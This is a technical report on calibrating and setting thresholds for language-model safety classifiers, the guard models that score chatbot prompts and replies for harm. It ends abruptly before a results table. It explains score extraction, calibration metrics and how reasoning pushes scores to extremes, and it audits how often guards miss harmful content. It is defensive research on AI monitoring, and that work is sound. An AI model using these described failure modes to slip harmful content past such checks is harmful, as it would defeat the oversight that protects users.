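# Calibration and threshold setting of language-model safety classifiers

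## Safety classifiers, their scores and what calibration means

A safety classifier for a language model is a program that reads what a user types to a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and estimates whether the text is harmful. Most recent ones are language models themselves. Developers train or prompt them to judge text against a stated policy, and researchers call them guard models or guardrail models. A guard model gives a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually based on a harm score between 0 and 1, which is the probability the model assigns to the text being harmful. The chatbot's operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores at or above it.

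Calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match the actual frequency of harm. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of items with a harm score of 0.8 are harmful. Threshold setting is choosing the score at which the classifier treats an item as harmful. An operator can set a workable threshold on badly calibrated scores, but only within limits, and much of the subject concerns finding those limits.

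### Before and after the chatbot answers

Many products check both the user's prompt and the main model's answer. An input guard scores the prompt before the main model receives it. If the score reaches the threshold, the product refuses and saves the cost of running the main model. Otherwise the main model writes an answer and an output guard scores it, because an innocent-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. The product may have to hold text back until the output guard has scored it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some products run only one of the two checks, and a single guard model can score prompt and response in one call.

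Researchers call checking a user's message prompt classification and checking a chatbot's reply response classification. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) write prompt classification as $p(Y \mid X)$, the probability of a label $Y$ given the user's input $X$, and response classification as $p(Y \mid X, R)$, where $R$ is the chatbot's reply. Response classification includes the input because a reply such as "use two parts to one" may be harmless pancake advice or dangerous instructions, depending on the question. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta likewise tells developers using its guard model to leave the reply out when checking the user's message and to include both when checking the reply.

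### The open guard models

Five families with downloadable weights come up again and again, and their version numbers need some care.

Meta lists Llama Guard 4 as the latest version of its Llama Guard safety classifier. It has 12 billion parameters and takes both text and images as input. The first line of its output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

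Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page describes two generations of its safety classifier. ShieldGemma 1 classifies text and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, while ShieldGemma 2 classifies images and has 4 billion. ShieldGemma 1 is therefore still the current version for text.

WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, separately predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

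Granite Guardian is IBM's family of safety classifiers. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page presents version 4.1 as the new release, although the code examples in its documentation still load version 3.3. The model answers "yes" or "no" to whether a text meets a criterion, which can be one of IBM's or written by the user. It can reason at length before it answers.

Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its Qwen3Guard family in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The models come in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and two variants. One variant judges a complete prompt or response, and the other checks a response token by token while the chatbot is still writing it.

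Mistral, the French AI company, released a guard model with 3 billion parameters in August 2026. The company's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes it as matching or beating open guard models up to seven times its size.

Research on calibration has not kept up with these releases. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, including the first three versions of Llama Guard, but WildGuard is the only one of the five families' current text models that they tested.

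### From a score to a decision

With a single threshold, the system either blocks a prompt or allows it. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks a prompt with a harm score of 0.62 and allows one with a score of 0.31. An operator who wants a third option can set two thresholds. For example, the system could allow prompts that score below 0.3, block those that score 0.9 or higher, and send the rest to a human reviewer or a larger classifier.

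A guard model that outputs only a word still has a hidden threshold. If it prints "unsafe" whenever that word is more probable than "safe", the threshold is 0.5 and the operator cannot change it. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper behind Google's image classifier, lists this as a shortcoming of some existing classifiers, since applications differ in how much risk they tolerate. Google's solution, described in its *ShieldGemma model card*, is to output the probabilities of the words "Yes" and "No". Mistral AI does the same with Shieldstral and calls the resulting score calibrated. (The next section explains how developers get such a score from a language model.) When a guard model answers free-form questions, the wording determines whether a high score indicates harm or safety. A high probability of "yes" is a high harm score for "Does this content promote physical violence?" but a low one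 for "Is this image safe to show to a minor?"

At any threshold, the classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful item through, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. Recall is one minus the miss rate. The two error rates together are the classifier's operating point.

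In ToxicChat, a test set of prompts that people typed into a public chatbot demo, about 7% of the prompts are harmful. A set of 1,000 prompts with 7% harmful would contain 70 harmful prompts and 930 harmless ones. If a threshold of 0.4 flags 63 of the harmful prompts and 93 of the harmless ones, recall is 90%, the miss rate is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 10%, but most of the flagged prompts (93 of 156) are harmless. If raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves 49 harmful and 19 harmless prompts flagged, the false-alarm rate falls to 2% and the miss rate triples to 30%.

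Benchmarks often reduce this to one number, the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful). In the example, raising the threshold increases F1 from 0.56 to 0.71, but the operator of a service for children might well prefer the lower threshold.

Qwen3Guard shows that the operating point can matter a lot even when no numerical score is involved. It has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The Qwen Team created the training labels for it by marking the items on which a stricter and a looser model disagreed. An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode) without changing the model's weights or verdicts. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 on ToxicChat of 68.9% in strict mode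 and 82.8% in loose mode. On prompts from another test set, Aegis, strict mode does better, with an F1 of 91.4% compared with 76.0% in loose mode. The report's average for the model uses the better mode on each benchmark, which an operator with mixed traffic cannot do.

Researchers use AUROC to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, and it equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Artificial Analysis reduced every model's answer to a safe or unsafe label before scoring it, so its comparison shows only one operating point per model. A guard model that looks too restrictive there might do better than its rivals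 at another threshold, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would.

### Harm score and confidence

Studies of calibration report one of two quantities, and the difference is easy to overlook. The harm score $s$ is the probability of "harmful". Confidence is the probability of whichever label the classifier chose, which for two labels is

$$c = \max(s,\ 1-s).$$

A prompt with a harm score of 0.05 therefore has a confidence of 0.95, in the label "safe". Confidence never falls below 0.5.

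Liu and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if a share $p$ of the decisions it makes with confidence $p$ are right. An operator who sets a threshold on the harm score needs a stricter condition, that a share $s$ of the items with harm score $s$ are harmful. A classifier can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, a classifier might give 100 prompts a harm score of 0.9, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 prompts a harm score of 0.1, of which none are. Every decision then has confidence 0.9, and 180 of the 200 decisions, or 90%, are right. Yet the share of harmful prompts in each group is ten percentage points lower than the score implies. Measuring calibration by confidence hides this because it pools the two groups, so overconfidence in the "unsafe" decisions cancels underconfidence in the "safe" ones.

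Hosted moderation services return scores between 0 and 1 that cannot simply be read as probabilities, so Liu and colleagues left these services out of their study.

### Measuring calibration

Nobody can observe the true probability that a single prompt is harmful, so researchers group items and compare averages. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ decisions into $M$ bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and computes

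$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of items in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that the classifier got right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. To measure the calibration of the harm score instead, one bins by harm score and replaces accuracy with the share of items that are harmful.

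Suppose a guard model makes 100 decisions. In 80 of them its confidence is 0.95, and 68 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. In the other 20 its confidence is 0.65, and 12 are right, an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.05. Then

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.09,$$

or 9%. In both bins confidence exceeds accuracy, which is what overconfidence means.

Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor, so this classifier, at 9%, is just within the limit. In the upper bin, however, it made 12 errors in 80 decisions, whereas a confidence of 0.95 implies 4. Whether an ECE of 9% is tolerable depends on how the scores will be used, which the rule of thumb doesn't take into account.

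ECE can also miss calibration errors. Opposite errors within a bin cancel, so the result depends on where the bin edges fall. ECE also weights each bin by the number of items in it, so it mostly reflects calibration where most of the scores lie. If 990 of 1,000 prompts are plainly harmless and score near 0, the scores of ten ambiguous prompts near the threshold could each be off by 0.5 and add only 0.005 to ECE, even though those ten are the prompts the threshold is most needed to classify.

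Three other tools appear beside it.

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal for a perfectly calibrated classifier and fall below it for an overconfident one. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, and at which confidence levels.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the harm score and the outcome, counting a harmful item as 1 and a harmless one as 0. Lower is better, and a classifier that gives every item a harm score of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

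Negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. For a single item, $-\ln q$ grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. It is 4.6 when $q$ is 0.01 and 6.9 when $q$ is 0.001.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose three invented classifiers score the same ten prompts, two of which are harmful. Classifier A gives the harmful prompts 0.99 and the harmless ones 0.90. Classifier B gives all ten prompts 0.20, the share of prompts that are harmful. Classifier C gives the harmful prompts 0.95 and the harmless ones 0.05.

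| Classifier | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right order, inflated scores | 1.0 | 0.722 | 0.648 | 1.84 |
| B: the average rate for everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| C: right order, sensible scores | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

Classifier A ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but its scores are poorly calibrated. It gives eight harmless prompts a 90% chance of being harmful, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks all ten prompts, while a threshold of 0.95 makes no mistakes. Classifier B is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, because it gives all ten prompts the same score and any threshold blocks either all of them or none. The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood both rate B above A, even though A is the better classifier for anyone who can change the threshold.

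A's fault is easier to repair than B's. With a few labelled examples, someone can map A's scores onto better values while keeping their order, which produces something like C. No such mapping helps B, because its scores don't distinguish one prompt from another. So it makes sense to check ranking first when choosing a guard model, and calibration when deciding how to use it.

### Who needs calibrated scores

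An operator with plenty of labelled examples from their own traffic can try out thresholds, count the errors and keep the best one. This only requires the scores to rank items well, as long as the traffic and the model don't change. Calibration matters when people read the score as a probability. For example, a deployer may choose the threshold by weighing how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1, but only if one in ten items scored 0.1 is actually harmful. Calibration also matters when an operator compares scores across harm categories or guard models. A score of 0.7 for fraud from one model and 0.7 for self-harm from another may correspond to quite different rates of harm, and swapping the model while keeping the old threshold can change what gets through without anyone noticing. The need for calibration is perhaps clearest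 where a product sends unsure cases to human review. An overconfident classifier gives scores near 0 or 1 even to items it gets wrong, so the review queue stays short and reviewers never see those errors.

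## How a score is obtained from a language-model classifier

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. To get a harm score, developers usually use the values computed just before the guard model writes its verdict.

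### Reading the verdict token

The developer first puts the policy and the text to be judged into one prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's text classifier, the prompt contains one policy, such as the one on hate speech, and a question about whether the text violates it. Google runs the model once per policy and takes the largest result as the overall score. The probability that the text violates at least one policy can be higher than this score. In both designs the wording of the policy is part of the classifier, so editing it can change the score of an unchanged message.

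The model then processes the prompt up to the point where the verdict belongs, and the developer reads the logits of the two verdict tokens. It helps if each verdict is a single token, as "safe" and "unsafe" are for Llama Guard, because one reading is then enough. The last step is to discard the rest of the vocabulary and rescale the two remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. With $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for the logit of "safe", the harm score is

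$$s = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}.$$

Liu and colleagues scored all nine of their guard models this way, using the pair of words each model had learned, such as "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no".

If the logits are 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.0 for "safe", then $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39, $e^{0.0}$ is 1, and the harm score is 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Logits of 12.0 and 10.0 give the same score, because the score depends only on the difference between them. That difference is the log-odds of the score, $\ln(s/(1-s))$. A difference of 4.6 gives a score of 0.99 and a difference of 6.9 gives 0.999, so a few units of logit can move an uncertain score close to 1.

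Discarding the other tokens loses some information. If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.0088 and "safe" 0.0012, it was 99% likely to write something else, perhaps an apology or the start of an explanation, but the rescaled score is still 0.88. This seldom matters when the prompt leads the model straight to a label. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used prompts of this kind and found that the label probabilities typically added up to nearly 1 before rescaling. The risk is greater when someone uses a general chatbot as a makeshift guard, and it's easy to check for by adding up the label probabilities before rescaling.

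The score is the model's probability of writing "unsafe" rather than "safe". Training on labelled examples pushes that probability towards the proportion of similar texts that are actually harmful, but the calculation does not guarantee that the two match.

### ShieldGemma's formula

Google's version of the calculation has two adjustable numbers, a temperature $T$ and a smoothing constant $\alpha$:

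$$s = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}.$$

Here $LL$ is a token's log-likelihood, the logarithm of its probability over the whole vocabulary. When $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to plain renormalisation.

The temperature divides the log-odds. In the example above, $T = 2$ cuts the log-odds from 2.0 to 1.0 and the score from 0.88 to 0.73, while $T = 0.5$ raises the score to 0.98. When $\alpha$ is zero, changing the temperature never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of two items. Fitting $T$ to labelled data is called temperature scaling, a recalibration method covered in a later section.

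The smoothing constant pulls scores towards 0.5, and it pulls hardest when the model gave little probability to either verdict. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, a score of 0.88 falls to 0.82 if "Yes" has a probability of 0.88 and "No" 0.12, but to 0.52 if they have 0.0088 and 0.0012. Smoothing therefore restores some information about the total probability of the two verdicts, which renormalisation discards. Unlike temperature, it can also change the order of items. A prompt with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 now scores 0.58, above the prompt at 0.52, though it ranked lower before smoothing. With these settings, no score can exceed 0.92.

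Google evaluated ShieldGemma with $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, so its published results don't show the effect of either adjustment. *ShieldGemma 2* uses the same formula for images. On Google's own image benchmark, using the written "Yes" or "No" instead of the best threshold on the score lowered F1 by only 0.8%. An operator who cares much more about one kind of error than the other would gain more from moving the threshold.

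### What Llama Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian expose

Inan and colleagues read Llama Guard's score from the probability of its first output token. The category codes on the second line are ordinary generated text, so to get a score for one category, the developer puts only that category in the prompt and reads the first token's probability again. Meta trained the model for this use by removing categories from the prompts at random. In some training examples, it removed every category that the text violated and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to judge only by the categories listed.

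WildGuard's written verdicts are binary, and *ShieldGemma* describes it as a classifier with only a binary output. But its weights are public, and Liu and colleagues obtained probabilities from its label tokens. WildGuard gives three separate verdicts, so users have to read the logits for the one they want to score.

Granite Guardian outputs "Yes" or "No" along with confidence scores for the presence and absence of the risk (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, *Granite Guardian*, 2024). During development, IBM ran early versions on 11,000 unlabelled examples and had people label those with confidence closest to 0.5, where a human label would improve the model most. The early versions had classified only 409 of the 11,000 replies as unsafe, so IBM selected 400 uncertain "Yes" cases and 600 uncertain "No" cases.

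Choosing training examples by how close their scores are to 0.5 misses the cases in which a model is confidently wrong. Google chose examples this way, but also kept 10% of the confident ones in case some were mistakes.

### Other ways to get a score

**Stated confidence.** The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a confidence score. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 100, and compared the stated confidence with scores from the verdict tokens. They set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless items, then measured recall over nine safety datasets. With reasoning off, average recall was 30.6% for token scores and 10.0% for stated confidence. With reasoning on, it was 16.8% for token scores and 15.5% for stated confidence.

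Token scores and stated confidence mostly ranked items in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. But models output only a few distinct confidence values, which is a problem at strict false-alarm limits. Suppose a model's highest value is 95, and it outputs 95 for 40% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones. A threshold of 95 gives a false-alarm rate of 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing, so recall at a 1% limit is zero. Recall for stated confidence was zero on three of the nine datasets, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning on, however, stated confidence beat token scores on three datasets, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset its recall was 29.0%, compared with 6.7% for token scores.

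**Agreement among sampled answers.** A developer can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score. For a guard that answers directly, this gives a noisy estimate of a probability that can be computed exactly from the logits. If the true probability is 0.88, a score based on ten samples has a standard error of about 0.10 and can only be a multiple of 0.1.

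The evidence so far suggests that sampling offers little benefit even for a guard that reasons first, although each sample can follow a different line of argument. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampled the reasoning of GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an open guard for text and images, five times per item. Two independent samples disagreed on only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of image items, so a score based on agreement would be exactly 0 or 1 for most of the traffic.

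**A trained risk score.** Developers can train a model to write a score with a defined meaning. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to output a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100, along with its reasons. Most public datasets have only safe and unsafe labels, so the team had a stronger language model score the training examples against a written rubric. They then rescaled each score to fit the original label, using 0 to 40 for safe items and 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 70 became 28 for an item labelled safe and 82 for one labelled unsafe. After initial ordinary training, reinforcement learning rewarded the guard for naming the right category and for scoring close to the target.

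Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's scores calibrated, by which they mean that higher scores go with more severe harm, not that 60% of items scored 60 are harmful. An operator can still set a threshold on the scores, and FlexGuard is meant to let stricter and looser platforms use different thresholds. Anyone who needs a probability would have to use labelled data to fit a conversion from the scores.

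**Probes and classification heads.** A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a probability, so the model never has to write a verdict. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, is close to this. It condenses the request, the reply and any image into one vector, compares that vector with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content, and converts the difference in similarity into a harm score. Strictly speaking, a probe leaves the language model as it is, whereas Na also trained a small set of added weights inside it. (Probes return later in the report as a cheap first stage.)

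**Comparing how well each label explains the text.** LLaDA-Guard turns the usual question round. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built it on a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. Their guard is given a label and estimates how likely the text would be if that label were correct. It does this once for "unsafe" and once for "safe" and takes the difference,

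$$d = \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe}),$$

which it converts into a harm score of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. When the guard judges a reply, the user's prompt stays visible as context and only the reply counts as the text.

The model can't compute these likelihoods exactly, so it estimates them by hiding a random 15% of the tokens, measuring how well it can predict them given the label, and averaging over three such samples for each label. If the text is 7.39 times as likely under "unsafe", then $d$ is 2.0 and the harm score is 0.88, the same as in the earlier example.

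That conversion assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. If only 7% of traffic is harmful, as in ToxicChat, Bayes' rule turns the same evidence into a probability of 0.36.

One argument for this method is that the guard has to account for the whole text it judges, while a verdict token can depend on a few suspicious words or on the wrong part of the conversation. Lek and colleagues tested the second problem by attaching each of 250 safe replies first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. The share of replies judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard, but didn't rise for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma also uses verdict tokens but has separate templates for judging prompts and replies, so a better template seems to fix this fault without a new kind of model.

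LLaDA-Guard was also scored by reading a verdict token directly from its own weights. Over five datasets, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking without a threshold, averaged 0.889 for the direct reading and 0.916 for the likelihood comparison. This difference probably overstates the advantage of the likelihood comparison, because the model was trained to compare likelihoods and not to write verdicts.

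### When token probabilities are hidden

Some of these methods need more access to the model than a hosted service allows.

| Method | What the user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token renormalisation | Logits or token log-probabilities | Scores pile up near 0 and 1 after reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Text output only | Few distinct values |
| Agreement among samples | Text output only, many calls | Coarse, and often unanimous |
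| Trained risk score | Text output from a model trained for it | Measures severity, not probability |
| Probe or classification head | Internal activations and labelled data | Needs training for each model |
| Likelihood under each label | The model's weights | Several passes per item, and an assumed share of harmful traffic |

Some hosted models return token probabilities, while others return only text. Google's researchers had no access to GPT-4's weights, but OpenAI's interface returned the log-probability of the first token, and *ShieldGemma* describes how they converted it into a probability of a policy violation. If an interface returns only text, the remaining options for a general-purpose model are to ask it to state its confidence or to sample its answer repeatedly. Both methods can roughly rank uncertain items for review. The evidence from QwQ-32B suggests that neither is a good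 basis for a strict limit on false alarms, and that an operator who needs such a limit would do better to run an open guard model alongside the hosted one.

### What reasoning does to the score

Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before the verdict. A developer can still read the two verdict logits, but they now depend on the reasoning as well as on the text. If $x$ is the text and $r$ the reasoning, the developer reads $p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$, whereas the model's overall probability of an "unsafe" verdict is

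$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r).$$

Once the model has written three sentences about why a request is dangerous, the next word is almost certain to be "unsafe". A score based on that word's probability therefore doesn't reflect the model's earlier uncertainty about which argument to make.

Chegini and colleagues compared language models with and without reasoning, on safety classification and on detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. The safety tests used five ordinary language models, three reasoning models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on safety examples with written reasoning. They switched reasoning off in the reasoning models by inserting an empty thinking section. In the reasoning condition, they let the model finish, added the opening of the answer up to where the label belongs, and read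 the logits there.

Reasoning raised the trained Llama model's average accuracy across the nine safety datasets from 76.9% to 80.6% at a threshold of 0.5, but it did much worse at stricter thresholds.

| Limit on false alarms | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of harmless items, and many of those errors had scores close to 1. Reducing that rate below 1% requires raising the threshold above nearly all of the errors' scores, which also excludes most of the harmful items it had correctly flagged.

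To see where the confidence came from, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict at that point. In one example, an untrained Llama model gave a harmless ToxicChat prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start and 99% by the end. Averaged over all the false alarms, the harm score rose steadily towards 1. Some of that rise is due to selection, because an item only counts as a false alarm if its score ends above 0.5. But selection doesn't explain why the scores end near 1 rather than at, say, 0.7.

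Reasoning corrects many errors. The untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and introduced 63 new false alarms. The model's recall at the 1% limit was nearly the same in the two modes, at 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without. Training on reasoned examples created the large gap, lowering recall with reasoning by 15.7 percentage points and raising recall without it by 8.2. However, QwQ-32B had a large gap without any safety training. Its recall was 8.1% with reasoning and 31.7% without.

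The study presents its results as a trade-off between accuracy and recall at strict thresholds. For safety classification, that framing may overstate the benefit of reasoning. AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models, including the trained Llama (0.884 against 0.855). Reasoning's accuracy advantage at a threshold of 0.5 may arise partly because 0.5 is a poor threshold for the direct scores. An operator who can choose the threshold might recover some of that accuracy without using reasoning.

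Na found that scores were even more concentrated at the extremes in GuardReasoner-VL-3B, where 99.8% of the verdict-token scores were zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard, which outputs a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, and fitting a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. Its scores also separated easy items from hard ones, and setting aside the least confident half lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%.

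ResponseGuard did this with little or no loss of accuracy on replies, scoring an F1 of 77.3% compared with 76.6% for the reasoning guard. On prompts, the reasoning guard had the higher F1, 78.7% to 75.9%. The median verdict took 10 seconds with reasoning and 68 milliseconds without.

The two guards differ in their underlying model, size and training objective, so the experiment can't show that reasoning alone caused the difference in scores. Rounding may also have contributed. Na ran the models in a 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1, and if the final probabilities used that format too, very high scores would round to 1. Anyone reading scores from a reasoning guard should compute them from the logits at higher precision. Still, Chegini and colleagues found the same pattern when they switched reasoning on and off within one model.

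### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues propose running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores. Suppose two prompts score 0.999 after reasoning, but 0.90 and 0.30 without it. The averages are 0.95 and 0.65, so a threshold can separate the prompts again.

The method worked well for detecting unsupported answers. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. The safety results are less impressive. These are the averages over the nine safety datasets for the five ordinary models, again as recall at a 1% false-alarm rate:

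| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

Averaging does better than reasoning alone for every model, but it beats the direct score by at most 1.3 percentage points and does worse than the direct score for two of the five models. At a threshold of 0.5, averaging is more accurate than direct answers for four of the five models. The smallest model gains the most, rising from 54.5% to 67.2%. Averaging is therefore useful to an operator who cannot change the threshold from 0.5. An operator who can set the threshold and wants few false alarms would gain little from running a full chain of reasoning on every message.

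The researchers also tried adding a sentence that told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, asking for 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same 1% limit, but overall the direct scores were still better.

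## Measured calibration of open guard models

Liu and colleagues presented the first systematic audit of guard-model calibration at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested nine guard models on public benchmarks and computed ECE with 15 bins. Every guard's average ECE was above 10%, their threshold for poor calibration. Later studies report lower figures, sometimes for the same guard on the same benchmark, so it is not obvious which findings are reliable.

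### The first audit

Six of the nine guards judge both prompts and replies: three versions of Llama Guard, a defensive and a permissive version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard, and WildGuard. The other three judge only replies. They are MD-Judge and two classifiers built for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation set, ToxicChat, SimpleSafetyTests, Aegis, XSTest (whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones), HarmBench and WildGuardMix for prompts. For replies, they used BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, and the reply sets of HarmBench and WildGuardMix. The table gives the average ECE for each task, the ECE for HarmBench prompts alone, and the average ECE over the five prompt sets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts.

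| Guard | All 7 prompt sets | HarmBench prompts | 5 mixed prompt sets | 4 reply sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 68.1% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 8.8% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Aegis (defensive) | 22.7% | 50.5% | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| Aegis (permissive) | 22.0% | 59.4% | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 6.3% | 18.1% | 18.8% |
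| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | 28.0% |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | 17.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% |

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. ECE varied widely across datasets, however. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set.

The usual fault was overconfidence. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their decisions with confidence above 90%. Confidence varied more for the two Aegis guards and MD-Judge, and Liu and colleagues do not count these three as overconfident, although the Aegis guards' ECE is no better than the others'.

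When nearly every decision has a confidence close to 1, ECE roughly equals the error rate. The original Llama Guard misclassified about 28% of the WildGuardMix prompts, and its ECE on them was 28.6%. A high ECE for such a guard therefore often means that it makes many mistakes with high confidence.

Liu and colleagues give separate error rates for the three Llama Guard versions on nine mixed benchmarks. The miss rate was higher than the false-alarm rate in 26 of the 27 cases, often by a lot. For example, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful ToxicChat prompts and flagged only 5% of the harmless ones. The exception was Llama Guard 3 on HarmBench replies, where it flagged 35.3% of the harmless replies and missed 3.7% of the harmful ones.

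### Benchmarks with only harmful prompts

All 239 HarmBench prompts and all 100 SimpleSafetyTests prompts are harmful, so a guard's only possible error on either set is a miss. A confident miss adds nearly the prompt's full weight to ECE. If a guard is 97% sure that a harmful prompt is safe, its confidence exceeds its accuracy on that prompt by 97 percentage points.

Llama Guard's calibration error of 68.1% on HarmBench prompts comes mostly, but not entirely, from confident misses. It missed 49.8% of the prompts, so the misses could account for at most 49.8 points, even if it had been completely certain each time. At least 18 points must come from prompts that it flagged correctly but with low confidence. Because confidence never falls below 50%, those correct flags can contribute at most about 25 points, which leaves at least 43 for the misses. Llama Guard was therefore on average at least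 86% confident when it missed a prompt, and at most 64% confident when it caught one.

The all-harmful sets also distort comparisons between guards. Without them, the range of average calibration error on prompts shrinks from 14.4–28.5% to 15.5–20.7%, and the permissive Aegis guard replaces WildGuard as the best calibrated. Across the three Llama Guard versions, the average over all seven sets fell from 28.5% to 16.1%. The newer versions catch far more of the blatant requests in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, but their average error on the five mixed sets is about the same as before.

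### Newer guards

Lek and colleagues measured twelve released guards alongside their own LLaDA-Guard, on six mixed benchmarks and one, PHTest, that contains only harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as a question about killing a mosquito. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

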